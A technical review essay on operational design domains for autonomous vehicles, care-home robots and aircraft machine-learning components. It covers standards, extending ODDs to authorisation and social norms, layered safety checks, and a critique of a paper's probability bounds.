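# Extending operational design domains beyond physical conditions: sensing, context, authority and social norms

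## What an operational design domain covers and why some want to extend it

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which engineers have designed an autonomous system to work and for which the evidence of its safety holds. The idea comes from automated driving. A driverless shuttle may be safe on an airport loop but not on a motorway in snow, so a claim that it is safe means little unless it includes where, when and in what weather. The ODD records these conditions in writing. Within the ODD, there are usually further limits on what the system may do, such as a top speed or a list of permitted actions. The ODD and those limits together form the operating envelope.

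The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features, and the list is deliberately open. One example is a vehicle that drives itself only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Each feature has exactly one ODD, however varied the conditions in it, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within bounds. The wording may change, since the technically equivalent ISO edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021),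 has the status "to be revised".

### What the ODD is for

Safety engineers search for hazards within the ODD and draw their test situations from it, and their safety claim applies only within it. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomy, traces the ODD's limits to two sources. Some come from what the vehicle can perceive. A camera may work badly in bright sun at an oblique angle, for example, so the ODD should cover lighting. Others come from what the vehicle can physically do, since water or ice changes its stopping distance. The developers then have to show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, notices when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they can't, they can restrict the ODD until they can.

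Hawkins also points out that leaving an important condition out of the ODD is dangerous, because the people doing the assurance may never consider it, and it then turns up on the road as a hazard nobody planned for.

The industry association ASAM wants computers to do part of this work. In the concept text for ASAM's *OpenODD*, a machine-readable language for writing ODDs, a safety engineer derives a catalogue of situations for hazard identification from the formal ODD, then measures how much of the ODD the chosen scenarios cover. The first full release, ASAM's *OpenODD* (2025), followed in April 2025. Some regulators also ask manufacturers to declare their ODD when applying for a permit.

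It is easier to support a claim that a system works when its ODD is narrow. SAE International points out that driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers and mostly out of the weather. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that most autonomous systems in use work in bounded environments, deal with few kinds of people or have simplified functions, and are reliable only within those limits. The limits need not be a fault, but a claim that a system "works in the real world" is usually incomplete without them.

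### Three classes of condition, and three domains

*Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sorts driving conditions into three top-level classes. Scenery elements are things with a fixed position, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A bridge that opens for ships also counts as scenery because it stays in the same place. Environmental conditions cover weather, particulates, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are whatever moves, including the vehicle itself.

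Suppose a town buys a driverless shuttle. The scenery in its ODD is a loop of local roads with one roundabout and a school zone. The environmental conditions are daylight and at most light rain, which ISO defines as less than 2.5 mm an hour. The dynamic elements are cars, cyclists, pedestrians and the shuttle's own speed, up to 30 km/h. If the writer lists only "rainfall", the ODD also includes cloudbursts, because under ISO's rules a broad attribute includes all its narrower ones. Similarly, naming a zone includes everything in it except what the writer expressly excludes.

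The town's conditions include heavy rain. ISO uses the term "target operational domain" for the real-world conditions in the place where a vehicle is meant to be deployed. The target domain describes an environment in which several makers' vehicles might run, whereas the ODD is a specification of one system. Here the target domain is wider than the ODD, so the shuttle needs some provision for days when the weather exceeds what it was designed for.

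The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle right now. For the shuttle, it might consist of the roundabout, two cyclists and 6 mm of rain an hour. The ODD allows the roundabout and the cyclists but not the rain, so the shuttle is outside its ODD even though it has never left its route. ASAM lists confusing the ODD with the world itself as a known misuse of the term, and the confusion does harm in cases like this.

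### The membership check and the minimal risk condition

The membership check compares present conditions with the ODD. The driving system normally does this while it drives, though in trials a safety operator or a dispatcher may do it instead. ISO also expects some forecasting, so that the system detects the ODD's boundary well before reaching it.

At any moment, a vehicle is either inside its ODD or outside it. ASAM requires a sharp boundary across all the attributes in an ODD, while accepting that no list of attributes will ever be exhaustive. That boundary can include a time limit. For example, a manufacturer may define its ODD as including up to two minutes of heavy rain. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature can rely briefly on its map and the vehicle ahead, and it remains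 within its ODD. If the lines disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

ISO's responses to an exit from the operational design domain include handing over to a person, switching to a degraded mode with lower performance, and bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3, where a person must stay ready to drive, that person may have to stop the car. At Level 4, the system must be able to do so alone. It might stop in its lane, pull out of traffic first, or return to a depot. Stopping doesn't remove all risk, since a car stopped in a live lane still obstructs traffic.

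ISO's standard does not include requirements for monitoring, but it does require whoever writes an ODD to give an objective measurement for each attribute. Social norms are hard to measure objectively, unlike rain, and much of the difficulty in extending the ODD comes from this requirement.

### The standard picture was never purely physical

Existing definitions of an operational design domain already cover more than road surface and weather, including some rules. SAE International's definition includes time of day. ISO lists zones under scenery, and these include areas with their own driving regulations, such as school zones, environmental zones, geo-fenced areas, and whole regions or states. A rule changes at the edge of an environmental zone even though the road surface stays the same. An earlier US government taxonomy, one of those Hawkins recommends as a check against omissions, had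 already made zones a top-level class.

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists not only terrain and weather but also traffic laws, social norms and the customary ways in which road users signal and negotiate with each other. The list, which also appears in the blog post *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, includes keep-out zones and lanes whose direction changes with the time of day. It also includes the freshness of map data, because a car needs a current map to follow rules tied to a place. Koopman and Fratrik said the list was probably incomplete. Hawkins, reviewing it, thought the infrastructure and communication items stood out, and made no special comment on the social norms.

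Naming a norm is not enough to check it. The 2019 list includes customary signalling as something for engineers to consider, but gives no way to measure it.

Sources also disagree about whether legal limits belong in an ODD. SAE International gives the example of a car that can drive anywhere in the United States but may not cross into Canada or Mexico for legal or business reasons. SAE still classes the car as Level 5, the level with an unlimited ODD, because the restriction doesn't come from a limit of the technology. On that view, legal limits fall outside the ODD. Yet SAE accepts in a footnote to the same document that a manufacturer may set its ODD partly for business reasons, and ISO considers the ODD important for complying with laws.

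There is some value in distinguishing technical limits from legal ones. The evidence for a vehicle's safety no longer applies once the vehicle crosses a technical limit, but it may still be driving safely, though unlawfully, after crossing a legal one. Someone investigating an incident will want to know which kind of limit the vehicle crossed.

### Five dimensions

The argument for putting them together comes mostly from people thinking about robots and AI agents that work inside institutions. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, want the ODD to cover legitimacy as well as feasibility. For example, a robot may be able to get down a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy bars it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that most audits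 of AI systems assess general properties without specifying an operating envelope. It proposes giving every kind of AI system an ODD that includes the field of application and the roles of the humans involved.

A dimension, in what follows, is a group of conditions that people describe, and perhaps certify, apart from the others. The care-home robot that Bensalem and colleagues use as their example has five:

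- The physical dimension covers geometry, surfaces, obstacles, weather, and the motion of the system and of things around it.
- The perceptual dimension covers which sensors are working and what they can make out at present.
- The contextual dimension covers time of day, occupancy and restrictions on access.
- The governance dimension covers who has authorised the operation and which policy zones apply, a policy zone being a bounded place where an authority's rule permits, limits or forbids it.
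- The normative dimension covers social and ethical conditions such as privacy, restricted roles and the ranking of values.

Bensalem and colleagues regard the first three dimensions as established and only the last two as an extension. This slightly overstates how established the perceptual dimension is. The road standards include visibility, but SAE International treats a radar that stops working as a system failure, not an ODD exit, and ISO puts conditions inside the vehicle in an annex under another name, "operational design conditions". Governance is less new than it looks, since ISO already includes zones. The newer element is who authorised the particular job.

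ISO allows writers to add attributes if they justify them, put them in the right place in the hierarchy and avoid conflicts with existing attributes. Finding the right place can be awkward. A rule tied to an area can go under zones, but a patient's wish not to be filmed doesn't fit under scenery, weather or moving objects.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Engineers like to call such dimensions orthogonal, or independent, and the word can mean at least three things.

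One is product form, which means that any allowed value on one dimension can be combined with any allowed value on the others. For two dimensions, this can be checked with a swap test. If the ODD has product form and allows the combinations (a, b) and (c, d), it must also allow (a, d) and (c, b). Conversely, if every pair of allowed combinations passes this test, the ODD has product form. This is because if a occurs in the ODD on the first dimension and d on the second, then (a, b) and (c, d) are allowed for some b and c, so by the test (a, d) is allowed too.

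ISO supplies an example that fails. An automated car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and up to 40 km/h when it rains. So (dry, 60) and (rain, 30) are both allowed, and the test swaps their speeds:

| | 30 km/h | 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | allowed | allowed |
| Rain | allowed | not allowed |

The domain excludes driving at 60 km/h in rain, so weather and speed do not have product form, meaning that not every allowed speed can be combined with every allowed weather condition. The manufacturer could restore product form by capping the speed at 40 km/h in all weather or by excluding rain, but either change would rule out good driving conditions. It could instead keep the condition that links speed to weather, as ISO asks when attributes depend on each other.

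With more than two dimensions, the swap test has to treat one dimension separately and all the others as a group. A robot might cope with any two of darkness, crowds and a wet floor, but not all three. Checking only pairs of these conditions would miss the problem. The swap test finds it by comparing (dark, uncrowded and dry) with (light, crowded and wet), because swapping the light levels produces (dark, crowded and wet), which the robot can't handle.

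Two dimensions of an ODD are statistically independent when knowing the value on one doesn't change how likely each value is on the other. An ODD can have product form without this independence. For example, a shuttle might be allowed to run in fog or clear air, morning or afternoon, in any combination. Half its hours are mornings and a tenth are foggy. Foggy mornings would make up 5 per cent of its hours if fog and time of day were independent, but 10 per cent if all the fog comes before noon. In the second case, a test plan that samples fog and time of day separately would contain half the foggy mornings it should. Dimensions can also be independent in an ODD that lacks product form. School hours don't depend on the weather, but an operator may still rule out heavy rain during the school run.

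The third meaning is separate certification, in which each dimension is approved on its own evidence, perhaps by different bodies, and the approvals are then combined. For the car in the rain, one assessor might approve dry and wet weather and another might approve speeds up to 70 km/h. Simply combining these approvals would permit 70 km/h in the rain, which neither assessor examined. This method is safe only if the safe conditions have product form, or if the assessors approve less than they could. Otherwise one assessor has to write a condition that the other must respect, and the certification is no longer fully separate.

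Statistical dependence matters when approvals can be wrong. If two approvals each have a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is between 1 and 2 per cent, depending on how often the errors coincide. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their five dimensions may interact, but still treat them as independently certifiable when deciding whether a robot is inside its ODD. Whether this simplification is harmless depends on how the dimensions interact.

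SAE International describes the ODD as orthogonal to the levels of driving automation, but this established usage is loose. It is accurate for Levels 1 to 4, since a feature at any of these levels may have a small or large ODD. It is inaccurate for Level 5, because a Level 4 car can be confined by its technology to one city centre, while the definitions rule out a Level 5 car with that limit.

Anyone who proposes a further condition for an ODD should therefore be able to say what it adds to the existing attributes and who sets it, whether the manufacturer or somebody else who may change it later. They should also be able to say how the system or a person checks it before or during operation, and whether it separates from the other conditions and, if so, in which of the three senses.

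## A care-home robot with five kinds of operating condition

Bensalem and colleagues explain their wider ODD through the example of a care-home service robot. A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that each resident is well and has had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and leave residents alone during rest periods. The robot works on two floors with moderate foot traffic. It has a mobile base, an arm that gives way when it meets resistance, a camera that also measures depth, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A large language model (LLM) turns the caregiver's request into a plan.

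Their May 2026 position paper contains no experiments. No robot ran the errand, and the probabilities are illustrative. But the example is detailed enough to show how a robot's safety checks might include non-physical conditions, and where that gets difficult.

### Three layers of checks

Bensalem and colleagues divide the checking among three layers. Each layer has a contract under which it guarantees certain things with some probability, provided certain assumptions hold. One layer's guarantee serves as the assumption of the next.

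The user layer runs before the robot has observed anything. It checks that the caregiver may make this request, then compares the plan with the request, the home's rules and some ethical constraints. It rejects plans that make the water delivery unconditional, enter a room during rest hours without a caregiver's override, or go through a bathroom with the cameras on. It can approve a plan, ask for clarification or refuse. It guarantees that an approved plan breaks no policy and visits only rooms where this caregiver may send the robot.

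The operational layer estimates the state of the building from sensor data and compares it with the ODD. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so this layer blocks the visit and notifies the caregiver. The robot may use the poorly lit corridor to Room 12 only below a speed cap. If the robot leaves its ODD, this layer brings it to a minimal risk condition.

The functional layer runs continuously while the robot moves. When a resident steps into the corridor, it makes the robot hold its position. During the handover in Room 12, it limits the arm's force with a control barrier function, a mathematical filter that changes a motor command only as much as safety requires. In Room 18, moved furniture is blocking the delivery point. The functional layer can't resolve this alone, so it sends an updated obstacle map up to the operational layer, which can revise the constraints or request a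 new plan.

Bensalem and colleagues defend this division by arguing that the facts become available at different times, and this part of their case is persuasive. A plan exists before the robot moves, the light in the corridor is unknown until the robot observes it, and a trajectory doesn't exist until the robot is driving. An approval given at the start therefore has to rest on a guess about the light or a worst-case assumption.

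They also claim that any adequate design must have three separately certified stages. This claim is harder to test because they count a single component that runs the checks in sequence as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so it is hard to see what could be a counterexample. Their argument also requires the system to decide authorisation before execution, using only the information available at that point. The errand casts doubt on this requirement, since the user layer approves a visit to Room 15 and the operational layer then finds the room closed.

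### Five dimensions and one verdict

The five dimensions belong to the operational layer. Bensalem and colleagues define each with a short list and don't sort the events of the errand among them. The last two columns here are one plausible sorting:

| Dimension | Contents, as defined | On the errand | How the robot could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | geometry, obstacles, dynamics | moved furniture in Room 18 | camera and lidar |
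| Perceptual | sensor availability, visibility | poor light in the corridor | image quality, self-tests |
| Contextual | time of day, density, access restrictions | rest hours | a clock and the home's timetable |
| Governance | authorisation regimes, policy zones | rooms open to this caregiver's requests | a record kept by the home |
| Normative | restricted roles, privacy constraints | no cameras in the bathroom | a written rule and a labelled map |

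The closure of Room 15 could go in three of these rows. It is contextual because it restricts access. It is also a policy zone if the home has a rule about clinical procedures, and the reason for that rule may be the resident's privacy. The overlap is harmless while one team writes the whole ODD, but if each dimension has its own assessor, all three could reasonably assume that another had covered the closure.

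The operational layer uses all five dimensions to produce a single verdict on whether the estimated state of the world is inside or outside the ODD. Bensalem and colleagues want the same estimate to always give the same verdict, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision. They describe this as an engineering choice, and it is a sensible one, but it doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct. If the robot wrongly estimates that Room 15 is free, the check will repeat any error that results.

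A risk score accounts for uncertainty one step earlier and helps set safety margins. Bensalem and colleagues write this score as the probability that the estimated state lies outside the ODD, but once the robot has its estimate, that probability is either 0 or 1. They presumably mean the probability that the actual state lies outside the ODD, given the estimate. For light, the robot can use such a score by requiring somewhat more light than it needs. Permission to enter someone's bedroom has no similar margin, so even with a 95 per cent chance of being allowed in, the robot would have to ask.

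The robot is allowed in the dim corridor, but with a speed limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, has more natural terms for this than yes and no. In its scheme, the system may allow, restrict, deny or escalate a requested action. The corridor is a case of restriction, and Room 15 is a case of denial.

### The autonomy envelope and the strictest limit

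Inside the ODD, an autonomy envelope sets the robot's level of autonomy, its permitted actions and a horizon (the stretch over which it may act on its own). The operational layer could, for example, leave the robot in the corridor but require a person to confirm each time it enters a room.

Every layer also issues caps, which are limits on quantities such as speed or force, and zones where the robot may not operate. Bensalem and colleagues combine them by taking the lowest cap and the union of the forbidden zones:

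final cap = min(user cap, operational cap, functional cap)

forbidden area = user zones ∪ operational zones ∪ functional zones

Suppose the user layer limits the robot to 0.8 metres per second near residents, the operational layer to 0.5 in the dim corridor, and the functional layer to 0.6 while it carries water. When all three conditions hold, the robot may drive at no more than 0.5. If the user layer forbids the bathroom and the operational layer forbids Room 15, the robot must keep out of both. The order of the layers makes no difference, and no layer can lift another's ban. A care home could therefore add a prohibition without loosening any set by the manufacturer.

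Industry already uses a similar rule in *VDA 5050*, the German automotive association's interface between fleets of mobile robots and the software that directs them (VDA, 2026). Where zones overlap, the lowest speed limit applies, and a blocked zone overrides every other kind.

The rule works only when one limit is clearly stricter than the other. Two opposite one-way rules, for example, can't be ranked by strictness. VDA doesn't allow zones that prescribe a direction of travel to overlap, because the resulting behaviour would be undefined.

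A simpler problem arises with distances. Bensalem and colleagues include "proximity bounds" among their caps. If the user layer requires the robot to stay 1 metre from residents and the functional layer requires 0.5 metres, the lower number is the less strict rule. The engineers would have to notice this, but could then easily fix it by taking the larger number for minimum distances or rewriting the limit so that lower means stricter.

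Caps and bans also can't express duties. The robot would stay within every limit if it never left its charging dock, but somebody would still need to check on the resident in Room 15. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a very cautious layer could block all action, and they don't resolve the conflict between safety and usefulness.

### The dim corridor and the camera-free bathroom

The dim corridor is a good place to test whether the five dimensions can really be certified independently, as Bensalem and colleagues assume.

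Suppose the robot can detect a person 4 metres away in good light and 1 metre away in poor light. It takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.5 metres to stop from a speed of 1 metre per second, and 0.5 metres from half that speed. So the robot can safely drive at 1 metre per second in good light and at 0.5 in poor light. If the speeds are swapped, the robot drives at 1 metre per second in poor light and can't stop in time. The corridor fails the swap test, so visibility and speed do not have product form.

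Bensalem and colleagues include dynamics in the physical dimension, which counts against treating speed as separate from the ODD, even though the functional layer's contract lists "inside the ODD" and "below the speed cap" as two assumptions. Moving speed into the autonomy envelope wouldn't remove the dependence, because an assessor setting the cap would still need evidence about both how far the robot sees in poor light and how quickly it brakes.

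In the bathroom, the normative dimension affects the perceptual one. The rule against cameras leaves the robot with only lidar, so a safety case that relied on both sensors no longer applies. The robot might need the camera to recognise someone lying on the floor. A privacy assessor could then approve entry only with the camera off and a perception assessor only with it on, so the robot would have no approved way to enter. Privacy may also depend on who receives an image, which makes the rule harder to express as a simple choice between camera on and camera off.

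Another difficulty with rest hours is that they have to be checked twice. Time of day belongs to the ODD's contextual dimension, but on the errand the user layer checks for rest hours before the robot leaves. Suppose rest hours begin at 14:00 and the robot is due to enter Room 12 at 13:50, but a resident holds it up in the corridor for 15 minutes. The plan complied with the rule, but the robot would now enter during rest hours. The operational layer therefore has to check the time again, and the home has to keep the same timetable in both layers. The camera rule also needs two checks, because a plan to switch a camera off doesn't prove that it is off.

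In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, Bensalem and colleagues describe the general problem that parts that pass verification separately may not form a trustworthy system, because their assumptions or interfaces conflict. This problem can arise even if a robot runs five checks one after another and proceeds only if all of them pass, because the threshold in one check may depend on the result of another. The people who approve the thresholds then have to share their evidence.

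### Where a permission comes from

No sensor can observe an authorisation. A camera may detect a closed door, a nurse or a sign, but not whether the home has permitted this robot to enter. In Bensalem and colleagues' scheme, the operational layer receives the approved plan, the user layer's caps and zones, a written ODD and sensor data, and it estimates the state of the world from the sensor data. The written ODD can contain standing rules, and the approved plan can include permissions granted before the robot starts. Neither would include a procedure that began in Room 15 ten minutes ago, and Bensalem and colleagues don't explain how the robot would learn of it.

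*VDA 5050* has a practical answer, which is to send the permission as a message. VDA introduced its zones in version 3.0 for robots that navigate freely. One type, the release zone, works roughly like a door with a porter:

- Before entering, the robot sends a request to the fleet-control software.
- The software grants the request, puts it in a queue or rejects it. If no answer arrives in time, the robot must stay out.
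- A grant can have an expiry time, and the software can extend or revoke it.
- If permission lapses while the robot is inside, the robot stops, carries on or leaves the zone, depending on what the zone's definition specifies. If the definition specifies nothing, it stops and reports an error.

The last step would matter in Room 15 if a clinical procedure began while the robot was there, because stopping would leave it in the middle of the room. Stopping may be a good minimal risk condition for a robot that doesn't know where it is, but leaving is usually better when the robot is no longer permitted to be there.

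Messages can also arrive late. Under VDA's rules, the fleet software must treat a revoked permission as still in force until the robot acknowledges the revocation. This makes sense for traffic because it keeps the software from sending another robot into a space that may still be occupied. But it also means that the robot may briefly keep acting on the old permission after a resident withdraws consent.

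A message system also doesn't specify who may instruct the fleet software. In a warehouse that is probably the operator, but in a care home it might be a nurse, a manager or the resident, and they may disagree.

### The four safety figures

For the errand, Bensalem and colleagues give the user layer's guarantee a 0.95 probability of holding, the operational layer's 0.90 and the functional layer's 0.92. A run counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold.

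These estimates are loosely based on published results for other systems. The operational figure draws on *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models narrow jobs, such as medical scheduling, and then asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. The models failed to detect 12.24 per cent of the off-topic questions, and 70.72 per cent after another model had reworded them to look relevant. Individual models varied a lot. Among large models tested in English, Qwen-3 refused 99.32 per cent of the undisguised questions and Llama-3.3 69.73 per cent.

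Bensalem and colleagues assume that a purpose-built ODD checker would do a little better than the average, so they estimate 0.90. The basis for this figure is very different from a robot judging the light in a corridor or its right to enter a bedroom. They give a probability only for the operational layer as a whole, not for any of the five dimensions, so the example doesn't show how errors in five separate checks would combine.

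From the layer probabilities they calculate the safety of the whole system in four ways:

| Inputs | Result | Description in the paper | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three layer probabilities | 0.770 | lower bound | lower bound |
| Also a 0.02 chance that any given pair fails together | 0.830 | lower bound | upper bound |
| Also a 0.004 chance that all three fail together | 0.826 | exact | exact for these inputs |
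| 0.95, then 0.94 and 0.96 given that the earlier layers held | 0.857 | exact | exact for different inputs |

The 0.770 is a valid lower bound on the probability that no layer fails on a run. The layers fail with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. If no two ever fail on the same run, at least one fails on 23 per cent of runs, and any overlap makes that share smaller. Salako's *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025) describes bounds of this kind as the best possible when only the separate probabilities are known.

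Bensalem and colleagues hope to raise this floor, because the functional layer's controller can use a model that shares no parameters with the LLM, but the gain might be small. If the user and functional layers failed independently, they would fail together on 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 of runs. That independence alone would raise the floor from 0.770 to 0.774.

The 0.830 is a mistake. The correct calculation, by inclusion–exclusion, is:

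P(safe) = 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) + (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) − 0.004 = 0.826

The first bracket subtracts a run with two failures twice, so the second bracket adds it back once. The first bracket subtracts a run with three failures three times and the second adds it back three times, so the run would count as safe if the last term didn't remove it. The formula behind the 0.830 omits this last term, so its result is too high by exactly the probability that all three layers fail, which makes it an upper bound. In the paper's own table, the supposed lower bound of 0.830 is higher than the exact value of 0.826.

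The same information gives a correct lower bound. All three layers can't fail together more often than any two of them do, so the missing term is at most 0.02. The probability of a safe run is therefore between 0.810 and 0.830.

The error grows as failures overlap more. Bensalem and colleagues also calculate 0.860 for the case where each pair of layers fails together on 3 per cent of runs. The user layer fails on only 5 per cent of runs but overlaps with each of the other two on 3 per cent, so all three must fail together on at least 1 per cent. The true figure therefore can't exceed 0.850. They also call the formula valid up to a pairwise rate of 0.077, which is impossible here because it exceeds the user layer's own failure rate.

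The 0.857 comes from the chain rule, which multiplies the probability that the user layer holds by the probability that each later layer holds given the earlier ones: 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96. This is a correct formula for the same quantity as the 0.826, and the results differ because the inputs conflict. If the operational layer holds with probability 0.94 when the user layer does, the probability that both hold is 0.893. Given their separate probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the probability that both fail must then be 0.043, not 0.02. If it were 0.02, the 0.94 would become about 0.916, and the chain rule would give 0.826 once the 0.96 was also made consistent.

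Bensalem and colleagues interpret the higher figure as a possible benefit of filtering, because the user layer removes bad plans that would have caused trouble later. But on their numbers, it also means that the operational layer fails on 86 per cent of the runs in which the user layer fails. When the layer probabilities are fixed, raising the chance that the operational layer holds after the user layer has held always raises the chance that both fail together. Bensalem and colleagues treat the first increase as a benefit and warn that the second raises the risk. But with three fixed layer probabilities, more overlap between the failures of pairs of layers raises the guaranteed minimum of safety, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

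None of these figures would reassure a care home, since even at 0.857 about one run in seven would break some guarantee, though it might not injure anyone. Bensalem and colleagues call the formulas a certification target and don't claim they are ready for use. Real estimates would be hard to obtain because each step an LLM takes depends on earlier steps, and several layers may use the same model. The estimates would also have to be redone for each new model.

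### A separate permission for each site

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, treat permission to work at a particular site as a separate approval. Their proposal, a September 2026 preprint from the company Wybe Labs, starts by distinguishing what a robot can do from what somebody has authorised it to do. In the first of its three stages, a Google DeepMind benchmark tests whether the AI model respects physical safety limits. An independent body then assesses the abilities of the complete robot. Finally, the site operator and a named responsible person decide whether this robot may do this kind of task at this site.

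The final decision produces a grant that applies to one identified robot, one class of task and one site. The same robot may have a broad grant in a warehouse and a restrictive one in a care home, although its abilities haven't changed. The grant gives the governance dimension a record and a person accountable for it, both of which Bensalem and colleagues leave vague.

Eide and Holt also write down some of the dependencies between conditions. Their autonomy levels run from A0, where a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, which is unrestricted and for which no robot can currently qualify. Physically assisting someone can't go above A2, which has live supervision. A robot that learns on site can't go above A3. So a grant may combine A3 with conversation, or A2 with physical assistance, but not A3 with physical assistance. These conditions fail the swap test as the dim corridor did, but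 here the dependence is an explicit rule that every assessor can read.

The worked example is a robot that delivers meals in a care facility. It relies mainly on thermal and depth sensors and uses colour video only for authorised fault-finding, so a ban on ordinary cameras would affect its navigation less. In the assessment of its abilities, it falls short only on generalisation, scoring 720 points against a minimum of 750. Good results on other measures don't make up for this, and the outcome is conditional. The robot starts at A2 under a provisional grant. To move up to A3, it needs at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, correct use of its fallback procedure at least 98 per cent of the time, and no unresolved serious incidents.

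The test allows one intervention in 400 hours, and passing this part of it is weak evidence that a robot stays within that limit. A robot that needed help twice as often as the limit permits would still have about a 41 per cent chance of passing, if its failures came at random. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't validated their thresholds empirically.

Eide and Holt support their case for the later stages with an earlier DeepMind benchmark on which leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30 per cent of the physical constraints. Those models date from 2025, so the figure may not apply to current ones. The case for separate permission doesn't depend on it, because a robot that never broke a physical constraint would still need somebody's consent to enter a bedroom. But Eide and Holt overstate when they write that no existing framework has put the distinction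 between capability and permission into practice, since VDA's release zones had done so for access to an area six months earlier.

A grant also lacks the detail the robot needs for the original errand. It can establish that the robot may do wellbeing checks in this home, but not that Room 15 is closed for the next twenty minutes, so the robot still needs a current message from the staff. It would also need a current message about the grant itself. Under Eide and Holt's rules, a grant that no longer meets its conditions is automatically suspended and drops by one autonomy level, which could happen while the robot is on its way to Room 12.

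## Aircraft functions whose limits depend on sensor data

The care-home robot has one ODD for the whole machine, but aviation engineers also write ODDs for single machine-learning components inside an aircraft. Such a component receives images or numbers from sensors, usually after other software has processed them, so its ODD has to cover the quality of those data as well as the conditions outside. For example, a dirty camera lens may blur images on a clear day, which puts a component trained on sharp images outside its ODD.

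### An ODD for one component

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out the approach. It starts with the aircraft's operational domain, which is all the foreseeable conditions in which the aircraft must operate. Engineers divide this domain among the layers of the design, as they do with other requirements, and each layer's share is its ODD. The lowest layer is the "machine-learning constituent", made up of one or more trained models and the software that prepares their inputs and outputs. Each model also has its own ODD, often a smaller one.

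Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters include temperature, wind and ice, as well as brightness, contrast and blur for optical sensors. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and the aircraft's pitch and roll. System health parameters specify whether the component must keep working after problems such as a sensor failure. This makes the aviation ODD wider than SAE International's, which leaves out sensor failures.

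The worked example is a component used at take-off. Its ODD runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and from a standstill to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the local speed of sound). The model inside the component has a narrower ODD that starts at sea level, because there isn't enough data from take-offs below sea level to train it, although nothing about the air or the runway requires that limit. At a lower airfield, the component has to detect the altitude and keep the data away from the model.

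The ranges can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the manufacturer has to exclude them or raise the limit to 0.5. The take-off ODD also fails the swap test because its ranges include an impossible combination. An aircraft may be at a standstill or at 15,000 feet, but not both, since no runway is that high.

Faulty sensor data cause the most trouble when they look normal. Kaakai and colleagues describe a scaling error that turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The component then receives a reading inside its ODD and responds as if the aircraft had just taken off. Engineers can guard against this by comparing the reading with one from an independent source.

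In the other, harder case that Kaakai and colleagues describe, the ODD lists only altitude and Mach number, and the training data come from colder days. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft flying at the same true speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. The readings are in range, but the model's response suits a different situation. Kaakai and colleagues call such data "novelty" data. A monitor may catch the response if it is extreme enough, but it can't recognise the input as unusual because the ODD doesn't list temperature.

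### Ranges and the relations between them

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain each other. For instance, an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility.

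Suppose a camera has to find the runway during an approach. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, gives 500 lux as an example of a minimum light level for a vision system. The other ranges in this taxonomy are invented for illustration:

| Parameter | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.5 to 6 km |
| Angle of descent | 2.5 to 3.5 degrees |
| Roll | up to 10 degrees either way |
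| Light outside | at least 500 lux |
| Blur in the image | up to 4 pixels |
| Camera | working, no reported fault |

If a runway is 45 metres wide and the camera records 50 pixels per degree, the runway appears about 21 pixels wide from 6 km and 43 pixels wide from 3 km. Suppose the software needs 20 pixels to find the runway in a sharp image, but 40 when there are 4 pixels of blur. It can then find the runway from 6 km in a sharp image, but only from about 3.2 km in the blurred one. A distance of 5 km and a blur of 4 pixels are each within limits, but together they are outside the ODD, so the ontology has to contain the rule that links them. A weather report wouldn't be enough to check this rule, because the blur might come from vibration or dirt rather than fog.

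Some relations exclude combinations that can't occur, like the standing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Leaving one of these out wastes some testing, but leaving out the relation between blur and distance could lead an aircraft to rely on the camera when it shouldn't.

Listing a separate range for each parameter can make an ODD look larger than it is. In one small example from Christensen and colleagues' paper, two parameters, x and y, can't be negative and can add up to at most 2. Each one alone can be anywhere from 0 to 2, so the ranges describe a square with an area of 4. The allowed combinations form a triangle with an area of ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, so half of the square is outside the ODD.

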